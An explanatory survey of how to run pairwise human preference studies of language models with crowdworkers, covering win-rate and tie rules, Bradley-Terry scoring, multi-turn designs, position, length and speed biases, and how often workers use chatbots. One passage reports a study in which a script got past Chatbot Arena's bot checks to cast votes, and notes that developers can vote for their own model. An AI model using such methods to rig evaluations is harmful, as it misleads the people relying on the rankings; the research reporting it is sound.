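# Collecting pairwise human preference judgements from crowdworkers: controls against low-effort and LLM-assisted responses

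## What a pairwise preference study measures and how its answers go wrong

A pairwise preference study compares AI models by showing people output from two unnamed models, typically side by side under labels like "Model A" and "Model B", and asking which is better. Each choice is a pairwise judgement. Researchers collect hundreds or thousands of these judgements, and the share that favours a given model is its win rate. The models are usually large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text to write and answer in natural language, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Many participants are crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

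In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 Prolific workers in the UK and US compared 28 models, two at a time. Each worker chose a topic and typed messages that went to both models at once. The worker then marked "A better", "tie" or "B better" on five questions, four about particular qualities and one about the overall winner. The median session took about 15 minutes, and workers earned £9 an hour. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller and simpler study, in which 300 Prolific workers earned $3 each for completing a tutorial and judging ten pairs of ready-made chatbot replies. Each pair went to three workers, who each chose the more helpful reply.

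*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public voting site of the same name, where voters only choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The paper's reason for this design is that it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading scale.

A win rate does not measure whether either model is any good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Besides picking a winner or a tie, visitors could vote "both are bad". For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which means people had become harder to please. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, so the win rates did not reflect this change.

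### Counting wins and ties

Suppose 100 workers compare model A with model B. Fifty prefer A, 30 prefer B and 20 call it a tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, A's win rate is (50 + 10) / 100, or 60%. If the researchers drop the ties, it is 50 / 80, or 62.5%. If they keep the ties in the total but give no credit for them, it is 50%, which looks like an even split even though more workers prefer A than B. Petrova and colleagues count a tie as half a win.

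The choice of rule matters more when ties are more common. In that study, workers called a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner and 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. If 65 of 100 judgements are ties and the other 35 split 22 to 13 in favour of A, counting each tie as half a win gives A 54.5%, while dropping the ties gives A 63%. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the 63% will think the workers were much more decisive than they were.

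A tie may not be a sign that two models are equally good, although the half-win rule treats it as one. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three public voting datasets in which roughly 30–40% of votes were ties. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where any competent model gives much the same answer. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. A tie rate therefore depends a good deal on what people ask.

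### From win rates to scores

With two models a win rate is enough. With 28, some models will have faced stronger opponents than others, and researchers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model. This is a statistical model that gives each AI model a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. If d is A's score minus B's score, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

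A score difference of 0 gives a win probability of 50%. A difference of 0.5 gives 1 / (1 + 0.607), or about 62%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. The formula uses only differences, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. It can also be used to estimate a difference from win and loss counts. The 50 wins and 30 losses above correspond to a difference of ln(50/30), or about 0.51.

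A ranked list can make small gaps look large, so it helps to convert scores back into percentages. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), participants chose between two responses to the same marketing brief. The fitted scores of the top and bottom models differed by about 0.45, which implied that the top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time.

Bradley-Terry scores and raw win rates can rank models slightly differently. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, explains that a win against a strong opponent adds more to a Bradley-Terry score than a win against a weak one, while all wins count equally toward a win rate.

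The basic formula doesn't allow for ties. Petrova and colleagues use an extension with a parameter ν for how readily people declare a tie. If two models are equally good, the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), so a ν of 0.22 corresponds to 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 to 65%.

### Paid workers and unpaid visitors

A crowdworking platform recruits workers, screens them, handles payment, and lets the researcher reject bad work. De Langis and colleagues, for example, admitted only native English speakers with an approval rating of at least 95%. Prolific pays workers when the researcher approves their submission, and approval is automatic after 21 days, according to its *Submissions guide*. The platform removes workers who get too many rejections.

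Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows researchers to reject a worker who fails attention checks, shows clear low effort or finishes exceptionally fast, meaning three standard deviations below the mean time. It does not allow them to reject someone for scoring below their own threshold on an internal measure. They can exclude that person's data from the analysis, but they still have to pay. Prolific's example of low effort is a worker who was supposed to write a paragraph and typed a few words or gibberish. A click on "Model A" contains no comparable evidence of low effort.

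On the public voting site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote, as often as they like. The models' names appear after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. Voters are unpaid and come to use good models for free. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, whereas a paid study can recruit to quotas for age, ethnicity or politics.

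Crowdworkers and visitors to voting sites also have different incentives. Chatbot Arena, while it was called LMArena, told visitors there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure. A crowdworker with no opinion has to give one anyway to get paid, and earns more per hour by giving it quickly. On voting sites, however, a developer can vote for its own model. In October 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) showed that a script could get past Chatbot Arena's bot checks and vote. The script cast only ties, to avoid spoiling the data.

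### Four kinds of bad answer

In a paid study the trouble comes mostly from people who want to finish, and it takes four forms.

A *random* answer is a click that has nothing to do with the content. Random answers split about evenly between the two models, so they pull a win rate towards 50%. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a modest share of them reordered parts of a leaderboard.

A *habitual* answer follows a fixed rule that lets the worker skip the reading, such as always choosing the left side or always choosing the longer reply. Researchers can reduce the effect of the left-side habit by randomising which model appears where, as de Langis and colleagues did, because always choosing left then picks between the models at random. They can also correct for it afterwards. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data analysis, does this by including position preference in its Bradley-Terry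 model. Randomising sides doesn't fix the length habit, because a wordy model collects those votes wherever its reply appears. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 Prolific workers rate replies from 21 LLMs and instructed the models to keep to 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. Some people do read both replies and prefer the longer one, and their clicks look the same as habitual ones.

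Together these are low-effort responses, given without the reading or thought the task asks for. The other two kinds involve a machine.

An *LLM-assisted* answer is one to which a language model's output contributed, although a person submitted it. The worker might paste both replies into a chatbot, ask which is better and click accordingly, so that the study records the chatbot's preference instead of the worker's. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found rates of LLM assistance from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk, though in general surveys and not in preference studies. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests how far a model's preferences can be from people's. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, one story in each pair by a model trained to reason before answering and the other by a counterpart without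 that training. The reasoning models got 55.2% of the students' votes. An LLM judge, a language model making the judgement in place of a person, preferred them in 98.3% of the pairs. That judge was a purpose-built ensemble that scored each story separately, so a chatbot giving a worker quick advice might favour the reasoning models less strongly. But even half the judge's bias towards them would far exceed the students' slight preference.

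The last kind comes from an *AI agent*, software that completes a study by itself. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) calls this full LLM delegation. It reports 360 runs from nine agents, collected in early 2026. The agents were told to complete, without human help, the same survey that had been given to 3,242 people on Prolific. Xu and Malkin found no respondents using such agents in their surveys. But a preference study has no natural protection against them, because typing a few messages and clicking a button is not obviously harder than filling in a survey.

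### Why a preference has no answer key

Preference studies mostly lack correct answers to check workers' judgements against, unlike studies where workers label photographs of cats and dogs. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave their workers no guidelines on what a good reply looks like, because they wanted to record differences of opinion.

Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of Chatbot Arena votes and had graduate students judge the same pairs blind, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each pair. These experts agreed with each other 90% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo faced the much weaker Llama-2-13b, and 79% of the time when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ordinary visitors agreed with an expert 73–83% of the time. The researchers attribute the experts' disagreements mostly to questions with no true answer, and most of the additional disagreement between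 visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, which suggests that carelessness can lower agreement when a comparison depends on facts.

On open-ended questions it may leave none. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on the subject and committed to careful work. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They evaluated answers from four LLMs to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", judging the thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is

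(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that everyone always agrees, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Across four pairs of models and five qualities, the 20 kappas ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, with an average of about 0.06. Five were negative. If two options are equally popular, two people would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.06 means they agree 53% of the time. Agreement was slightly better when GPT-3.5 was compared with GPT-4o (0.10 on average) than when Llama-3-70b was compared with GPT-4o (0.01), but it was poor throughout.

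The sample was only four students, and they judged separate qualities, whereas most preference studies ask for one overall choice. That difference probably makes the result more worrying, because the researchers separated the qualities to make the task better defined. Studies that asked for a choice between two outputs found similar results. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversation, pairs of raters from a group of three agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time on average, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.23. The seven students who compared short stories had been picked from 70 applicants, trained and paid $100 each, yet their agreement was 0.07 on a scale similar to kappa. The researchers logged completion times, checked whether the results held with any one student left out, and surveyed the students afterwards. They concluded that the students had different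 tastes and had not been careless.

When De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that workers had to uncover it with the mouse, workers disproportionately skipped the later parts of replies. The researchers point out that someone who uncovers few of the words may be careless, or may have seen at once that one reply was clearly worse.

This rules out discarding workers who disagree with the majority. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing workers' overall rankings of the models instead, because people who differ on single examples tend to agree more in aggregate. That may work when the models differ widely in quality. It would have failed on the short stories, where one student chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another 36.7%. A worker clicking at random would have chosen it about 50% of the time, which is well within the range of the students' honest answers.

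## Designing a comparison that runs over several turns

Some faults appear only later in a conversation. A model may repeat itself, contradict an earlier answer or suggest a meat dish to a user who has said they are vegetarian. *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark for chat models, separates the ability to hold a conversation from the ability to answer one question by comparing a model's replies in multi-turn conversations with its own replies to equivalent single prompts. A study that stops after the first reply cannot measure conversational ability.

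A turn here means one message from the worker and the reply or replies to it. Extra turns make a study harder to control. The worker's second message depends on the replies to the first, so the conversations with the two models can soon diverge. Workers also have more text to read, which gives them more opportunity to skip some of it.

### Holding the conversation or reading one

A worker can talk to the models or judge transcripts of conversations that other people had. Researchers can reuse transcripts, by showing each one to several workers or by comparing a new model with logs from an older study. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) describe these advantages in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* but warn that people may find it harder to rate a conversation they took no part in.

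There is some evidence that people who read a conversation judge it differently from those who took part in it. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), MTurk workers talked to chatbots and judged the replies as they went. Expert annotators then judged 60 of the same conversations from the transcripts. Their agreement with the original participants was between 0.44 and 0.51, which the researchers call moderate.

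Readers also disagree with each other. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had 124 Prolific workers rate 200 finished dialogues about films on 18 qualities. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between dialogues. For a single worker it ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. If one worker's reliability is r, the average of k workers has a reliability of

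kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With about five workers per dialogue, this raised the figures to 0.41 and 0.69. These were ratings of single dialogues between two people, so the numbers don't apply directly to choices between models. But they suggest that a transcript needs several readers, which reduces the saving.

In a live study, every worker judges a different conversation, so researchers cannot check whether workers agree. However, each worker knows why they asked the question and whether the answer helped.

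Workers can also take different shortcuts in each format. If they are reading transcripts, they can skip to the last reply or paste both transcripts into a chatbot at once. A live conversation is harder to finish without engaging at all, because workers have to think of things to say, but they can have a chatbot write their messages.

### One message for both models, or separate conversations

HUMAINE, a study by Petrova and colleagues, used a single input box for both models. Participants had to complete at least three turns before judging, and the median conversation had six. An algorithm chose which two models each participant saw, favouring pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict. The participants came from 22 demographic groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within the UK and the US. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants.

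The single box sends the same messages to both models because the worker's questions would otherwise diverge. If one model gives a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, the worker will naturally ask them different things next, and the final choice will partly reflect those questions. Even with the same messages, the two conversations will differ because each model continues from its own earlier replies.

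Suppose a worker asks what to make for dinner with chickpeas. Model A suggests a curry and asks whether there is any coconut milk in the cupboard. Model B gives a full recipe for a salad. The worker types "Yes, one tin", and both models receive it. This answers A's question, but B asked nothing, so nothing in B's conversation shows what the worker is agreeing to, and its next reply may well be about a tin of chickpeas. B now seems worse than A at following the conversation, although the worker's message caused the problem.

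A careful worker can avoid this by writing only messages that suit both replies, such as "Can you make it spicier?" But then A's question goes unanswered, and a model gets little credit for asking useful questions. A single box also lets a worker read and reply to only one column, which puts the other model at a disadvantage because the worker ignores its replies and sends it messages written for the first model.

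In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a shared opening with separate conversations. They invited back 530 participants from the earlier PRISM study to compare four models: a standard Llama model, two versions fine-tuned on PRISM participants' preferences, and one whose instructions included information about the participant. Each participant typed one opening message, saw four replies and picked a favourite, which gave a comparison from before the conversations diverged. They then talked to each model in its own panel, for at least two minutes in total, and ranked all four.

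The order of these four models was the same in the opening choices and after the conversations. The model fine-tuned to the individual won 31.8% of the opening choices, against 28.5% for the one fine-tuned on everyone's preferences, 22.0% for the standard model and 17.7% for the one with personal instructions. After the conversations, the individually tuned model was still ahead, with 1.7 times the standard model's odds of coming first.

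Separate conversations caused the problem that Petrova and colleagues had wanted to avoid. Participants engaged more with the individually tuned model, and people may write more to a model they already like. The researchers could not tell from the full conversations whether length caused preference or the reverse, so they had to use the opening replies to separate the two effects.

The conversations were also short, and only 59% included at least three messages from the participant. Each participant discussed four topics with each of four models, for a total of 16 conversations in a session that averaged 52 minutes. Asking for so many conversations probably encourages people to do the minimum in each one.

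A study can also continue the conversation with only one model. In PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, participants saw replies to their opening message from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, and in later turns participants rated two alternative replies from it. Follow-up messages therefore always fitted the preceding reply, and participants had less to read. But they compared different models only on the first turn, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns.

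Smith and colleagues had both models share one history. Each model proposed a reply, the worker chose one, and both models continued from the chosen reply. In this design too, every follow-up fits the conversation that both models see. However, each model is continuing a conversation partly written by its competitor, so the comparison may miss a model's tendency to contradict itself. A model might also have an advantage when it wrote the previous reply. Liu and colleagues checked for this advantage in a similar design and found no consistent sign of it.

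### Judging every turn or once at the end

Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches using Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot. In the per-turn version, workers chatted with a pair of models for six turns and chose the better reply each time. In the per-dialogue version, other workers read two finished conversations, one with each model, and chose the speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. They tested the main BlenderBot model against a copy with no minimum reply length, a much smaller model, and a model of the same size that had not been trained on conversations.

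The table gives its win rates on the preference question. The per-turn figures leave out the opening turn, where the worker's message was always "Hi!" and the replies were mostly greetings.

| Opponent | Turns won | Conversations in which it won most turns | Whole-conversation judgements won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, shorter replies | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Smaller model | 52% | 49% | 56% |
| No conversation training | 82% | 93% | 70% |

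Per-turn judgements separated the models best when one model's replies often made no sense in context. Per-dialogue judgements did slightly better when the difference was subtle or, like reply length, built up over the conversation. The researchers caution that three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule.

The 93% is partly a result of scoring each conversation by which model won most of its turns. A model that wins each turn 82% of the time, independently, will win at least three turns out of five about 96% of the time. This scoring moves a win rate further from 50% without any new evidence about the models. The plain per-turn figure of 82% is still higher than the per-dialogue 70%, so the result for the model without conversation training holds. Against the model with shorter replies, the plain per-turn figure was ten points lower than the per-dialogue one.

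A more serious difficulty in applying these results to a study like HUMAINE is that the experiment changed two things at once. The per-turn judges had taken part in the conversation, whereas the per-dialogue judges had only read one. Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsense is more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation, so a worker who talks to both models and judges at the end might notice it too. Current models also rarely produce the kind of nonsense that made the per-turn method look so good in 2022, so the subtler comparisons are probably the better guide.

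Judging at the end also has a weakness, because workers may give the last replies more weight than earlier ones. In another part of the experiment, workers marked each reply from a single model and then rated the whole conversation. Their marks on later replies predicted the final rating more strongly than their marks on earlier ones. A worker who has stopped reading can also give a plausible answer after glancing at only the last pair of replies.

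Per-turn judging requires attention more often. It also let Liu and colleagues discard conversations in which a worker had made the same selection at every turn, such as always the first reply, a pattern that a single judgement at the end can't reveal. But making ten decisions is more tedious than making one, and a single pair of replies is easy to paste into a chatbot. Smith and colleagues also required a written reason for every choice, which discourages idle clicking, but each reason is a small writing task that a chatbot could do.

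### Free or assigned topics

Workers in HUMAINE chose their own topics. An LLM later classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information, 10.5% as requests for personal advice and 2.4% as technical assistance. The most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. Letting workers choose topics gives a fair picture of what they want to ask, and people can judge answers better on subjects they know. But the resulting win rate is weak evidence of how well a model handles tasks that few workers chose.

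PRISM asked participants for two conversations of each of three types: one about anything, one about their values and one about something controversial in their community. The last two types were included to draw out disagreement, because people who choose their own topic tend to ask neutral questions. PRISM-X kept the three types, added a fourth about emotional wellbeing and randomised the order. The advantage of the fine-tuned models did not vary significantly across the four types.

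Assigning the questions themselves gives more control, since every model then faces the same ones. It may also reduce the number of judgements a study needs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for two models, with ties left out:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, and n is the number of judgements that gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a win rate of 60% (δ = 0.1) takes about 263 judgements, and detecting one of 55% takes about 1,050.

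Lee found that preferences varied 1.5 times less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions, than on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask anything. Lee concludes that fixed questions make small leads easier to detect. The median lead was 28.5 points above 50% on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, which does not clearly support this conclusion. However, Lee attributes the large leads to selection, because pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes.

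Letting workers choose the topic gives honest ones a reason to read the answer, but it also lets bored ones ask the same easy question in every session. A prompt like "something controversial in your community" takes more thought, and some workers will ask a chatbot for ideas. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, and it drifted towards stock debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while the real people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Workers who let a chatbot choose their topics could narrow a study's range of topics in the same way.

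### Forced choice or ties

A worker who cannot declare a tie has to choose one reply even when both are equally good. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this in live chats of at least ten turns. Some workers had to choose one reply each time, while others ticked every reply they found appropriate, so they could accept both or neither.

For the closest of the three pairs, the forced choice gave a clear result of 62% to 38%. When workers could accept both or neither, they accepted only the first model's reply on about 43% of turns, only the second's on 37%, both on 14% and neither on 6%. Among the turns where workers accepted only one reply, the first model won about 54% (43/80).

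Liu and colleagues warn that a forced choice can exaggerate a small difference. This would happen only if workers broke ties by some shared habit, such as picking the longer reply, because random picks between equal replies pull the result towards 50%. Part of the gap may also be due to chance, since the forced-choice figure comes from only 198 turns in 21 conversations and has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

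A forced choice needs fewer turns to detect a difference between models. The researchers calculated that detecting a ten-point difference took 196 turns with a forced choice and 667 when workers could tick both or neither. But a forced choice makes honest workers with no preference pick an answer anyway, just as careless workers do. A tie button lets honest workers answer truthfully, though it also lets careless ones avoid deciding without looking careless. If ties count as half a win, heavy use of the button pulls a win rate towards 50%.

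Researchers can expect many ties when they compare a new version of a model with the old one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found ties in 44% of votes between versions of one model, against 35% between unrelated models. But when voters chose between versions, their votes were more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry scores predicted. A predicted 70% win rate would become about 76%. Counting ties as half wins made the effect roughly half as large, so the tie rule matters most when comparing versions of one model, which is the comparison a developer is likely to care about.

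Lee found that ties were concentrated among pairs with small leads, while Tang and colleagues found that the gap between two models' ratings hardly affected ties. These findings would fit together if ties depend mainly on how similar the two answers are. Two versions of a model often write nearly the same thing, whereas two unrelated models can have equal ratings and still give very different answers.

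### One overall question or several

HUMAINE collected judgements of the overall winner and of four specific qualities: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. Ties were least common on the overall winner (10%) and most common on trust, ethics and safety (65%). The tie rate on communication style was 17–20% in every age group, but on task performance it rose from 32% among people aged 18–34 to 39% among those aged 55 and over.

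Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65%. The models may have become equally safe, or ordinary conversations may not test safety. Someone who has asked two models for a pasta recipe has little basis for comparing their ethics, so a tie is the right answer. A high tie rate on this question is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. The researchers recommend separate studies with conversations designed to raise safety issues.

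Specific questions can reveal differences that an overall verdict hides. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked second for adapting to the conversation and twelfth for trust, though the trust ranking depends on the roughly one-third of answers that were not ties. More questions also require more clicking, and a worker in a hurry can choose the same model for all five.

Even attentive workers may not separate the qualities well. In HUMAINE's pilot, 514 people rated models on 30 qualities, and their answers were so strongly correlated that the researchers could not tell task effectiveness from reasoning. In Müller and colleagues' film dialogues, ratings of satisfaction, trust and usefulness also largely reflected one general impression. Smith and colleagues found that most per-turn win rates changed little whether they asked which reply was preferable, more human or more interesting.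 Workers who give the same answer to five questions may therefore be careless, or they may like one model better.

To turn HUMAINE's answers into rankings, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model so that different groups could have different preferences. On each question, every AI model has a baseline score, plus small adjustments for the worker's age group, ethnicity and politics. Model A's advantage over B for a particular worker is

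η = (A's baseline − B's baseline) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments) / √3

The √3 keeps the three adjustments combined on the same scale as a single one. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are then in the proportion e^η : ν : e^(−η), where ν is again the readiness to declare a tie. The method estimates all the groups together and keeps each group's adjustments small unless there is good evidence for larger ones, so that a few odd answers don't produce a dramatic result. Finally, it weights the groups to match the UK and US censuses.

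Suppose A has an advantage of 0.2. With the low ν of the overall question, A wins 54% of the time, ties 10% and loses 36%, which gives a win rate of 59% if ties count as half a win. With the high ν of the trust question, the same advantage gives 21% wins, 64% ties and 14% losses, for a win rate of 53.5%. Two questions can therefore show different win rates even if the underlying gap between the models is the same.

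The published score is a model's expected points from playing each of the other 27 once, with half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

Model rankings varied more with age than with ethnicity or politics. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Older participants also declared more ties on the overall question, 12.5% against 9.7%. A study that recruits mainly young workers may get a different winner and a lower tie rate, even if everyone answers carefully.

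### Names, sides, speed and length

Blinding hides which model wrote each reply, so that workers judge the replies and not the brand. PRISM-X reassigned its labels for each topic, so participants could not carry an opinion of "Model A" from one conversation to the next. Workers may still identify a model by recognising its style or asking who made it.

Randomising the positions matters because even people who read the replies slightly favour some positions. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, workers selected the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49%, with some selecting both. In PRISM-X, participants instead favoured the last of the four panels, ranking the model there first 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Since the direction of the bias changes with the layout, researchers cannot apply a standard correction.

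A per-turn study can shuffle the positions of the replies at every turn. In a side-by-side conversation, each model has to stay in its panel, so a worker who favours one side favours the same model throughout. Randomly assigning models to panels balances out this bias only across many workers.

Randomizing the models' positions also offers some protection when workers ask a chatbot to choose. Given the PRISM-X transcripts, GPT-4o ranked the model shown first as best 33.8% of the time and the model shown last as best 15.0% of the time. If workers paste replies in the order they see them, a fixed layout would give the same model this advantage every time.

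Response speed is harder to hide. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared on screen as the model produced it, or showed a stored one almost instantly. Across 265 texts shown both ways, a text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the same text less complete and more often incorrect when it appeared at once.

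Once both answers were appearing gradually, the slower one gained no detectable advantage. But each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance that people asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points.

People do sometimes prefer faster replies. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 participants talked to animated characters with different delays, and 31 of them favoured the one that answered in 1.5 seconds. A long silence from a character may feel quite different from text building up on a screen, but both studies show that delivery can change a preference.

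The delays in online studies are large enough to notice. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports that when replies were displayed gradually, the median time to the first characters ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds across set-ups, but in some set-ups one reply in twenty took over 20 seconds. Researchers can equalise the delays by holding both replies until both are ready to start, then releasing them at the same rate. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that held replies back to set the delay, then displayed them at 25 tokens (word fragments) a second.

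Showing both models' replies at the same speed makes the win rate a better measure of the text but a worse measure of the product, because real users notice when a model is slow. HUMAINE showed both replies at their natural pace, partly so participants could see the difference in speed. PRISM showed each reply only once it was complete, because some of its models could not stream text, and dropped any model that took more than 30 seconds.

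Length also influences choices. In the opening turn of PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of winning by 1.57, enough to turn an even choice between two replies into 61% to 39%. Controlling for length removed much of the advantage of the model tuned on everyone's preferences, though the individually tuned model kept a significant lead. Showing replies side by side probably makes length more noticeable. When Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot with the version that gives shorter replies, BlenderBot won 73–85% of side-by-side judgements across the three questions, while ratings collected for one model at a time implied a win rate of only 52–65%.

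PRISM limited each reply to 50 words, which reduced this influence and the amount of reading. Participants saw four replies on the first turn and two on each later turn, so an average conversation contained at most about 440 words from the models. A six-turn conversation in HUMAINE produced twelve replies. At 200 words each, that would be 2,400 words, or ten minutes of reading at a normal pace, and a typical session lasted 15 minutes, including the typing and the questions. The 50-word limit makes careful reading much more realistic and gives workers less reason to ask a chatbot for a summary. But it also prevents a model from showing that it can write a good long answer, which people often want.

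## How often workers use language models, and where in the task

Workers in a preference study can use an LLM for three parts of the task: writing their messages, choosing the better response, and explaining their choice if the study asks for a reason.

If a worker has a chatbot write the messages, the study loses the questions that the worker would have asked. The worker may still read both replies and honestly pick the better one, but the win rate then measures how well the models answer questions that no person wanted to ask. Checks for effort are unlikely to catch this. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to monitor the conversations and send feedback to workers who typed single words, pasted the same message repeatedly or seemed disengaged. A chatbot's message has none of these faults, and a worker who has just received such feedback might well ask a chatbot for something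 longer. Workers don't need a separate chatbot for this, since they can ask the models on the screen to suggest the next question.

If a chatbot chooses the *winner*, the response no longer records the worker's own preference. This can happen even when the worker treats the chatbot's answer only as advice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 judgements on subjective labelling tasks, some of them with labels suggested by an LLM. Workers who saw suggestions adopted so many that the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. They were no faster than the other workers, but they were more confident. LLMs also scored higher when evaluated against these labels, for some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the labels already reflected a model's opinions.

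Those workers were labelling texts and had not asked for advice. A worker who asks a chatbot for its judgement probably gives it more weight. The circularity would also be worse in a preference study if the chatbot came from the same family as one of the models being compared.

If a chatbot writes the reason for a choice, the study loses the worker's explanation, but the choice may be unaffected. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 Prolific workers each judged 20 pairs of replies and had to justify every choice in writing. The site disabled copying and pasting, and checked each justification for length, varied vocabulary and English. A worker might choose honestly all 20 times but use a chatbot to avoid writing 20 justifications, so an AI-written reason is weak evidence that a chatbot made the choice. A worker can also take the verdict from a chatbot and type "B was clearer" by hand.

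### Early estimates from a summarising task

The first estimates of how often workers use language models came from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around June 2023, the researchers paid MTurk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, a task they chose partly because it is laborious for people and easy for an LLM.

To detect LLM use, researchers trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before such tools were common. They then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It labelled 21 summaries (46%) as synthetic at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and from 20% to 45% for the lower one.

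The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries. The classifier labelled the other five as human. That is reassuring, but five summaries are too few to establish its false-positive rate, the share of honest workers it wrongly flags.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and four co-authors repeated the task four to six weeks later with 161 workers on Prolific, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). Three ways of estimating the rate of LLM use from the classifier's output gave 33%, 35% and 35%. The classifier labelled 55% of the summaries with pasted text as synthetic, against 9% of the rest. This difference supports the estimates because the classifier had no information about pasting. The paper also describes an experiment on discouraging LLM use.

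These figures describe one task in the summer of 2023, though they became the usual evidence that LLMs produce a third of crowdwork. Each worker shortened a long technical text for a fixed fee, and nobody had told them not to use an LLM. The platform also matters, since Xu and Malkin found far more LLM use on MTurk than on Prolific with the same survey.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers plainly came from a chatbot, including one with the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also paste for other reasons, so the 45% figure is ambiguous evidence of language model use. In the summarising study on Prolific, the classifier labelled nearly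 half the summaries with pasted text as human.

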